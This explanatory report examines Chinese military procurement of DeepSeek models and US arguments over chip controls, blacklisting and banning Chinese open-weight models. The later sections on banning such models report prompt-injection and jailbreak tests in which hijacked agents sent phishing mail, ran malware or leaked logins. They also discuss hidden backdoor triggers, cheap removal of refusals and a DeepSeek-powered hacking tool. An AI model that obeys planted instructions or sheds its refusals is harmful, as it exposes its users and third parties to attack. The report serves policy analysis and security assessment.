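# Chinese military use of DeepSeek and the dispute over Chinese open-weight AI models

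## What the records show about DeepSeek in the Chinese military

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, founded in Hangzhou in 2023, that trains large language models (the software behind chatbots) and publishes them for anyone to download. It released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and became famous the next month with R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek said that the two models matched the most advanced ones from OpenAI and Meta, and that it had spent $5.58 million on computing power, a figure AI experts thought too low. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, the news unsettled the stock market because it suggested that American AI companies might not have many of the advantages they were thought to have.

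By February 2025, units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) were asking suppliers for software built on DeepSeek. Reuters, several research groups and eventually two committees of the US House of Representatives collected these requests, along with patents and academic papers. People in Washington then cited the findings to argue for tighter chip export controls, blacklisting DeepSeek and banning Chinese models. Defenders of open-weight models replied that military use in China is poor evidence of how risky it is to run the same models elsewhere. Much of the dispute depends on what the PLA actually does with DeepSeek, which outsiders have to infer from procurement requests, patent filings, company publicity and a few statements by officials.

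### Running a model without its maker

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusted during training until the model gave good answers. A company such as OpenAI keeps that file on its own machines and sells access to it. DeepSeek publishes the file, which makes its models "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can download the file, run the model, train it further on their own documents and connect it to other software. Running it on one's own or rented machines is called local hosting. The developer of a locally hosted model cannot see what the user asks or switch the model off, and may not know that the user exists.

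IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) points out that a military buyer can specify a commercial model for a network cut off from the internet, just as a business in another country can run the same model family without sending its customers' questions to China.

Open-weight models appeal to an army mainly because they can run on isolated networks. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a paper from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers judged third-party models unsuitable for classified material. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Open weights let a unit start from a strong model it already holds, as PLA-linked researchers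 had done with Meta's Llama before DeepSeek was well known.

So the PLA could be using DeepSeek heavily without any help from the company. It helps to distinguish four claims: that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, that it has bought tools built on them, that it uses those tools in operations, and that DeepSeek itself helps. The evidence for the first claim is good, but it gets weaker with each one after that.

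### Counting the requests

In June 2025 an anonymous senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and affiliated defence organisations. Reuters could not verify the records, according to *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, NDTV's syndicated copy of the Reuters story.

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, gave the same figure that month. By late May, Haver had seen over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents of the PLA and the defence industry. She explained that one document could contain several references, so the number of documents was lower. It is not known whether the official used the same material, but if so, "150 times" does not mean 150 purchases, or even 150 requests. The earliest document she found dated from February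 2025, and most came from the next three months. She also found significantly more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen, Alibaba's model family, or to ChatGLM, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company Zhipu.

Reuters did its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that autumn. Its report, carried by The Jerusalem Post, said that a dozen notices PLA entities filed in 2025 indicated use of DeepSeek, while only one indicated use of Qwen. Nobody outside the PLA knows what share of the total the reporters saw. But like Haver's count, the ratio favors DeepSeek, and it is hard to explain unless PLA buyers preferred DeepSeek that year.

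The largest set of distinct documents comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a defence policy institute in Washington. Its study, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), reported that over six months "dozens of distinct procurement documents" on a PLA purchasing platform explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Jamestown gave Reuters the study before publication, but Reuters could not verify all the notices in it, according to the Reuters story reprinted in the Taipei Times (2025).

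Cheung and Lau put the platform's output at around 25,000 notices a day, or 4.5 million over 180 days. If the "dozens" of requests for DeepSeek number about 45, they make up about one in 100,000 notices.

That fraction is correct but nearly useless as a measure of the PLA's interest, because most of those 4.5 million notices have nothing to do with AI. AI-related requests are a better denominator. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 such requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. That is about 2,250 every six months, and 45 is 2 per cent of 2,250. The comparison is rough, because the CSET collection covers earlier years and includes requests for autonomous vehicles and virtual reality. Still, about 2 per cent of a military's published AI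 requests is not a trivial share for one company's product months after its release.

Both fractions also exclude the PLA's secret purchases. Outsiders cannot correct for this, and the most sensitive projects are presumably the most likely to be missing.

### What the units asked for

McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quotes several requests from CSET's continuing collection. In August 2025 a PLA unit wanted a system running on DeepSeek to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Most of these are office tasks, but analyzing flight paths and comparing images are intelligence work. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek in a command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. A third wanted a DeepSeek model for use with propaganda and "psychological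 attack" systems. Some of the same notices also deal with Nvidia chips, which matter to the argument over export controls.

The House report added newer examples. The House Select Committee on China announced the report on 20 November 2026, in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), as the result of a joint investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee. The investigation was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, and the military purchasing records were a smaller part of it.

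In the oldest notice that IANS describes from the report, dated October 2024, a buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models, not DeepSeek, on a military office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek. In a request for comments issued in May, the buyer wanted to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network with no internet access, for writing software and building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). In a notice of 2 July, the buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen, hosted locally, to help write medical records, check their quality and support clinical decisions.

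In 2025 the buyers that Reuters found nearly always named DeepSeek alone. Several of the House examples treat it as one of several acceptable products, with wording such as "DeepSeek or Qwen." These few notices cannot establish a trend, especially since the committee that chose them was arguing a case about Chinese models in general. But a unit that hosts its own models can switch between them by replacing a file, and the requests suggest that the buyers know this.

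Two procurement notices may describe the same military cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui Province for a range that had to integrate with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice of 10 July, for which IANS gives no year, that specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range with the same two capabilities in the same words. These could be two projects, since military buyers reuse each other's wording. They could equally be one, since the PLA publishes several kinds of document, including statements of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders, and a single project may go through more than one of them or be put out again after a failed round. Until someone compares the buyers and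 project names, it is safer to count only one cyber range.

An outsider can't easily do the matching either. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests they studied are no longer online, and that they left out citations to individual documents because the material is sensitive. Recorded Future holds Haver's source documents. Most of the public evidence therefore consists of what a few analysts report having read. There is no reason to think that any of them misread their material, and their separate collections agree on the broad picture.

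### From a request to a working tool

After the military issues a request, a company still has to win the contract, then build and deliver the product, and soldiers have to use it. Probasco and colleagues state that their documents "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted". They read the small budgets and three-to-six-month deadlines of many requests as a sign of trials and prototypes.

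McFaul and Bresnick are less consistent on this point. They write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" commercial models for military purposes, but a few paragraphs later they say that public procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The second statement fits the evidence they present, which is a set of procurement requests.

Contract awards are better evidence of purchases. Cheung and Lau found that private companies, rather than state-owned ones, had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. They say one of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm from a coal-mining region. The firm is eligible for classified work and builds its computing systems mainly on Huawei processors. Cheung and Lau value some defence contracts in the tens of millions of renminbi, but those are for AI hardware, so the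 sums do not show how much was spent on DeepSeek.

Haver found another supplier, TRS, which sells software for open-source intelligence, drawn from public material such as news and social media. TRS wrote in its 2024 annual report that it had rebuilt its large model on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, well before DeepSeek was famous. It listed "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defence University and its National University of Defence Technology among the customers of the intelligence version. In March 2025 the company announced that it had added R1. The customer list is among the most concrete public evidence of purchase, but it comes from the seller. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work, which is more reason to doubt what the product can do than to doubt that it was sold.

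Even a completed purchase may be small. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is low enough that a military can afford to try many things and drop most of them.

### Signs of actual use

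There is reasonably good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek for everyday work. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a South China Morning Post report of 23 March 2025 that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's latest models in a range of non-combat roles and was exploring combat ones. Cheung and Lau cite a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who took part in developing the J-15 and J-35 fighters, as saying in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and praising its potential for aeronautical research. They add that some military pilot projects are under way, and call adoption "nascent".

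None of three well-known examples from the Reuters review shows DeepSeek being used in combat. One is the P60, a military vehicle that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled in February 2025. It runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as a showcase, but Reuters did not report that any unit had received one, or explain which of the vehicle's functions DeepSeek performs.

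Beihang University, known for military aviation research, described in a 2025 patent filing how DeepSeek could improve a drone swarm's decisions against "low, slow, small" targets, meaning other drones and light aircraft. Reuters cautioned that patented technology is not necessarily operational.

Xi'an Technological University claimed that a DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task it said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, which covers the system's speed but not the quality of its assessments. To match the 48-hour figure, a human team would have to assess one scenario every 17 seconds, day and night, which is too fast for any staff officer to weigh up terrain and the placing of forces. The system's task was therefore probably much simpler than what planners mean by assessing a scenario.

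Chinese military authors also have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found strong backers among aircraft designers and at the National University of Defence Technology, who like that it needs less computing power and runs on Chinese chips. Even these institutions want military testing to confirm the promised gains. Specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms in the field, and that V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes reported uneven response times, results they could not reliably reproduce on a strained network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Others worried about data leaks and tampering.

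PLA-linked researchers complained about the models' response times, which people who had never run them would be unlikely to do. The criticisms are decent evidence both that these researchers are seriously testing DeepSeek and that, as of 2025, they had not found it ready for combat decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, so the published doubts may be out of date. The House committees, writing in late 2026 with newer notices, still did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

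### The company's own role

The claim that DeepSeek itself assists the PLA is based almost entirely on statements by the US government. The official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 said that the company "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations. The official added that this "goes above and beyond open-source access" to its models and that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. In October a State Department spokesperson repeated the first statement to Reuters on the record. The spokesperson's remarks, as Reuters quoted them, did not mention going beyond open-source access, so "support" there could mean only that DeepSeek published a model and the PLA downloaded it.

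The government did not name an institution that DeepSeek had served or produce a contract in either Reuters story. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use of its models. The allegation may well be true, because the official was describing government information, and intelligence agencies do not usually publish how they know such things. Procurement records cannot settle whether it is true, because a contractor can build a DeepSeek tool for the PLA from the public download. The suppliers described in detail by Haver and by Cheung and Lau are other companies, and their work as described does not require DeepSeek's help.

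The most specific public account of contact between a model developer and the PLA concerns Zhipu, another Chinese firm. In an annex to their report, the House committees wrote that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees inferred with "moderate confidence" that Zhipu and the bureau have a line of communication, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive US technology without a licence. If the committees are right, at least one leading Chinese developer has direct dealings with military hackers, which makes similar dealings at DeepSeek somewhat easier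 to believe but is not evidence that they happened. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more about either company than they could publish.

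## The argument for tighter chip controls and for blacklisting DeepSeek

The PLA's interest in DeepSeek matters to the debate over chip controls because DeepSeek trained its models on chips designed in the United States. Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Most of the chips in dispute come from Nvidia, which dominates the market. People who want tighter rules say that better chips help Chinese AI companies make better software, which the Chinese military then uses.

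McFaul and Bresnick argue that restricting chips slows China's commercial AI labs, so it should also slow the PLA. To their knowledge, these labs, and not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models. The labs, including DeepSeek, trained many of their models on US-designed chips, and the PLA asks for these models by name. This training argument holds even if the PLA never owns an American chip.

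They also argue that the PLA seeks to buy American chips for its own machines. That would be a reason for export controls even if DeepSeek did not exist.

### Chips for the PLA's own machines

The clearest example is from May 2025, when a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which have been under export controls since 2022. It wanted to use a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which probably concerns how objects appear on radar and heat sensors. Two months later, a buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made to fit within the export limits. In July 2024, a unit had tried to rent ten million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

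*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a study for the data company WireScreen, found that the PLA went on acquiring restricted chips for years after the controls began. The study drew on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a supply network of 374 companies. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for A100s or A800s. That period starts three years before the controls, so the total is not a count of attempted violations. WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages, which suggests that the controls made buying harder without stopping it.

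Reuters also examined two years of patent filings by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and seven sanctioned universities with a history of defence research, and found 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100. The same institutions filed 15 AI-related patents that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had trained the system on A100s. But according to The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story, none of these documents give a purchase date. A university could have bought A100s lawfully until September 2022 and still be using them. The patents are therefore weak evidence that chips are getting past the export controls, though they are good evidence that military-linked researchers like Nvidia chips.

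Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Reuters that "recycling small quantities of old, second-hand products" raises no security concern, and that restricted chips would be useless to a military without support and maintenance. In June 2026 he added that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the PLA had asked for, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*.

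### How DeepSeek got its chips

The senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 also accused DeepSeek of getting around the controls. The official said the company had "large volumes" of H100s, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official would not say whether the evasion had worked and gave no details of the shell companies.

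Part of this has some independent support. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it acquired after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 a rival chief executive had claimed. Reuters could not verify a number. Nvidia replied, in the story NDTV carried, that its own review indicated DeepSeek "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China and sold there until the United States restricted it in 2023.

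If Nvidia is right, DeepSeek broke no rule but still trained on American chips, and the training argument depends only on that fact. The smuggling claims matter more to the case for punishing DeepSeek and to whether tighter rules would work, since a company that can get banned chips through intermediaries will lose less from another ban.

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and that the PLA now used DeepSeek's models (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

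The committee had obtained internal Nvidia documents, which cover 2024, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* (Nellis, 2026). Moolenaar said they show Nvidia staff helping DeepSeek to train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He also quoted an internal remark that V3's full training had needed only 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a supported product for business customers.

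The short quotations in the letter establish that the companies worked together, but not what share of the savings came from Nvidia. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 contains the same figure for GPU hours and credits "co-design" in nearly the same words, so Nvidia employees may have been repeating DeepSeek's account of its success.

DeepSeek was on no US blacklist in 2024, and Moolenaar conceded that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, so Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. The PLA's known requests for DeepSeek began only in February 2025. The letter does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law.

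A few weeks earlier, the Trump administration had approved exports of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, on condition that exporters certify that the chips will not serve military users. Moolenaar argued that such a certificate is worth little if Nvidia could not foresee where its work with DeepSeek would lead. He wanted strict enforcement even if that meant no H200s reached China.

A certificate about chips would not have caught this case even if everyone had told the truth. DeepSeek could have kept every chip in its own data centre, given the military no access to them, and still published a model that the PLA downloaded. To prevent that, the Commerce Department would have to refuse chips to any Chinese lab whose models the PLA might use, which means nearly all the good labs. Moolenaar's evidence supports a broad ban better than more careful checks on customers.

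Nvidia answered that China already makes far more chips than its military could use, and that depending on American technology would make no sense for the Chinese military. In the statement as Nellis quoted it, Nvidia did not address what its engineers had done for DeepSeek.

### How far the replies go

Some evidence supports Nvidia's claim about domestic chips. Many of the PLA documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters could not confirm the shift but found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. If those chips are good enough to run a trained model, denying the PLA a few Nvidia servers would do little to hinder it.

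The chip controls probably hinder Chinese military AI research somewhat. A laboratory that asks for H100s by name has presumably decided that they are worth the effort of obtaining them, and Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defence Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

Nvidia's claim does little to answer the training argument, because it is about the chips that the military needs rather than those that DeepSeek and Alibaba need. A stronger reply would be that Chinese labs can train equally good models on Chinese chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that Zhipu trains on Huawei chips. They also say that DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips, but for running models, which is less demanding than training them. In a December 2025 letter opposing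 the H200 sales, Moolenaar (2025) described those chips as "generations beyond" what China can make. Nvidia and Moolenaar could both be right, since the military can have plenty of chips while the country's best labs are short of the kind they want.

Another reply is that running a finished model takes very little computing power. The DeepSeek model in the May 2025 request has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model, and sixteen could serve a whole laboratory. By contrast, training V3 on sixteen H800s would have taken about 20 years.

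No customs service will reliably stop purchases of sixteen chips, so chip controls are unlikely to keep the PLA from running models. This also weakens Rizzo's point about a hundred thousand chips. The PLA does not need that many to use DeepSeek, nor did DeepSeek need that many to train V3. A hundred thousand H800s working at the same efficiency would have finished the training in 28 hours. The argument about training still holds, and is arguably stronger. If the PLA can easily run models but buys far too few chips to train a leading one, it depends on labs that need chips in bulk, and large orders are easier to control.

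Opponents of tighter controls can also point out that nobody can recall published weights. The PLA can keep using V3 and R1 whatever happens to DeepSeek. New controls therefore can't end the use described in the procurement notices, though they could still slow the development of future models.

A stronger objection is that the PLA can download open models from any country, as its researchers did with Meta's Llama. If chip controls held DeepSeek back by a year, the PLA would lose only the difference between DeepSeek's next model and the best open model from anyone else. The military benefit of the controls could therefore be much smaller than the commercial damage to Chinese labs. McFaul and Bresnick do not discuss this objection. They show that better Chinese models help the PLA, but neither they nor Moolenaar estimate how much.

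### What a blacklisting would change

Blacklisting DeepSeek could mean adding it to either of two American lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporting advanced chips to China already requires a licence, so a listing would add less to those controls than it might seem. In 2025 its main effect would have been to stop DeepSeek from lawfully renting such chips abroad. Chinese companies could at the time lawfully use advanced American chips remotely, in data centres in unrestricted countries, unless they were on a US blacklist. The State Department official said that DeepSeek was seeking this kind of access.

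An Entity List entry restricts what others supply to DeepSeek. It would not take the model weights off the internet, or stop the PLA's contractors from building on them or American companies from downloading them.

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" restricts what the Pentagon itself can buy. It does not automatically block exports or freeze assets, as Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a year later the ban extends to goods and services that include their products, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The ban on contracts would have little effect on a firm that gives its models away, since anyone can download them without a contract. The later ban might affect a contractor whose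 software runs on a listed company's model, but it exempts components, and a model inside a larger program may count as a component.

The Pentagon's latest list of Chinese military companies, from June 2026, includes Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei but not DeepSeek, even though PLA buyers in 2025 asked for DeepSeek far more often than for Alibaba's Qwen. PLA demand for a company's free model is not enough by itself to put the company on the list. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) cites Alibaba's affiliation with two Chinese state bodies as the grounds for listing it and does not mention Qwen. The law also covers only companies that operate, directly or indirectly, in the United States.

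### The listing that Commerce held back

On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others. The Commerce Department had not acted on the decision. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) relays the report and the Chinese foreign ministry's demand that Washington stop "weaponizing" trade.

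A fuller account, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), adds that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. The department had added nobody to the list since October, which a CSIS researcher said was the longest gap in more than a decade.

Reuters' sources said officials held back from blacklisting DeepSeek because they did not want to escalate tensions with Beijing. Some coverage linked the decision more specifically to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), for example, had a subtitle that placed the decision ahead of that meeting. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, but the pause had begun months earlier and was still in place a month after the meeting. The summit may have been one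 consideration, but the Reuters report is not evidence that it was the deciding one.

As of early December 2026, DeepSeek appears to be on neither list, although a separate order in July required federal civilian agencies to remove its products.

The administration has both tightened and loosened the rules on chips. It halted H20 sales to China in April 2025, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how it reversed that decision three months later. It then let companies apply for licences to sell the H200 there, but banned sales to military users. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that companies with a parent in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are based, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

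On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced US chips. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters will need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027. It also extends licensing to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). If the rule works, it will deprive every Chinese lab of much of the rented computing power that blacklisting would have denied only to DeepSeek.

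## The argument for banning Chinese open-weight models

The chip rules do not stop an American company or agency from running a model that DeepSeek has already published. People who worry about Chinese models inside the United States therefore want limits on using them, and by late 2026 the federal government had placed some limits on its own use.

Some arguments for a ban apply only when DeepSeek runs the model on its own servers, as it does for its app and website, while others also apply to the downloaded weights. Only the argument that DeepSeek cannot be trusted as a supplier relies on the PLA's interest in its models.

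### A supplier that answers to Beijing

Supporters of a ban argue that a Chinese company has to help the Chinese state when told to, and that a company already serving the military has shown that it will. In December 2025, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, joined other Republicans in asking the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The Pentagon's next list, in June 2026, did not include DeepSeek.

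The point about Chinese law is the stronger half of the argument for a ban. It does not depend on the thin public evidence that DeepSeek itself helps the PLA, and it applies to every Chinese developer, including those whose models the military has never used. It matters most for the hosted service, which DeepSeek can change at any time. The company cannot change weights that users have already downloaded, so the only concern there is what it put into them beforehand.

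The House committees made a looser connection in their November 2026 report. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they pointed out that major American companies also used some of the model families named in PLA tenders. This overlap mostly shows that the PLA and American companies like the same models. It does not give the PLA access to those companies' computers.

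### Data sent to China

Anyone who types into DeepSeek's app sends text to a company in China. CyberScoop reported that in April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that the app and website act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data". The committee said the data travelled through infrastructure connected to a firm the US government had already designated a Chinese military company. This military link concerns the network that carries the data, and would exist even if the PLA had never used a DeepSeek model.

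This security argument is very strong for the hosted service, because a government office should not send its drafts to a server that Chinese intelligence can lawfully search. It mostly does not apply when the user hosts the model locally. Prokerala reports that the House committees agree that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs on American servers. They did not say this removes the risk entirely, and a model that outsiders can easily manipulate might still leak data from an American server.

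### What the weights might carry

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the best-known test of that danger when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Part of the evaluation dealt with agents. An agent reading a user's email may come across a message containing an attacker's instructions, such as an order to forward the user's password. A badly trained agent obeys those instructions instead of treating them only as text to read.

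CAISI set traps of this kind in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some of the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around refusals. R1-0528 then complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

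The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, featured the hijacking result prominently in its study of Chinese AI, *Red Lines* (2026). The study's summary describes the result in the present tense, although R1-0528 was by then a year old. It also gives the ratio without the underlying rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5, and the difference would matter to a company choosing a model.

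Even so, the test is a good reason for caution. A company that replaces an American model with R1-0528 in an agent that can access its email, without adding other protection, is taking a serious risk. Hosting the model in the United States doesn't help, because the weakness is in the weights.

Vulnerability to hijacking is not evidence of sabotage. Training a model to resist hijacking means exposing it to many such attacks, which takes time and money, and a developer who rushed this work would get the same test scores as a malicious one. The flaw would also make a poor back door, because any criminal can use it and a routine government test found it. A saboteur would more likely want a model that behaves well until it receives a trigger that only the saboteur knows.

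According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This flaw depends on a trigger, but it could be unintentional. Training a model to be evasive about Tibet, for example, could also make its code worse whenever a prompt mentions Tibet.

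The evidence of deliberate shaping is much stronger on politics. The April 2025 House report said that DeepSeek alters its answers to match Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal testing has found that leading Chinese models repeat approved narratives far more often than comparable American systems do. Chinese developers evidently do train the state's preferences into their models, and this is the best reason to fear that they might one day train in something worse. Users could not easily rule that out, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, and ordinary testing is unlikely to hit on one secret phrase that triggers it.

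This argument applies to both hosted and downloaded models, and it does not rely on any claim about the military. Its strength depends on what the model is used for, because a hidden flaw matters far more in software that controls a power station than in software that summarizes restaurant reviews.

### Dependence on cheap models

The argument about dependence would apply even if Chinese models had no flaws. CNAS writes that wide adoption gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Users are drawn to the models mainly by their low price. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese digest of the CNAS report, repeats its finding that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than similar American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Garbarino and Moolenaar quoted an estimate that the Chinese share of the world's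 AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later.

The two chairmen believe Beijing wants this. In the foreword to the November report, on the House Homeland Security Committee site, they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They say leading developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Beijing proposed restrictions on exporting certain advanced AI models in October 2026.

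A free, downloaded model keeps working whatever Beijing does, so it is not obvious how it creates dependence. China could cut off users of a hosted service overnight, but it could only withhold the next version from users of downloaded weights. That would hurt them if American developers had stopped making good alternatives by then. DoorDash, at least, is only modestly locked in. It told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

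A ban would remove Chinese models now to protect companies from losing them later. This could make sense if replacing the models now would be much cheaper than replacing them in five years. The argument depends on how fast companies' reliance on the models will grow, and military use is irrelevant to it.

### Tools for attackers

Open weights can also help people who want to do harm. According to the House chairmen, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model published so far.

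A company that hosts a dangerous model can watch for abuse and close accounts. Zhipu can't do either for copies of its weights, and the refusals it trained into the model are cheap to remove. According to the House report's figures, cited in Bot Mutiny, the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent at an estimated total cost of $4,400.

The chairmen also cite recent break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. Biology is another worry. According to CNAS, as reported by Huxiu, DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent.

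This argument has the most alarming evidence of them all but gives the least support to a ban on American use. The hackers who break into Korean banks do not follow American procurement rules, and they could use an equally capable open model from any country. The argument is almost entirely about downloaded weights, and it does not depend on whether the PLA also uses them.

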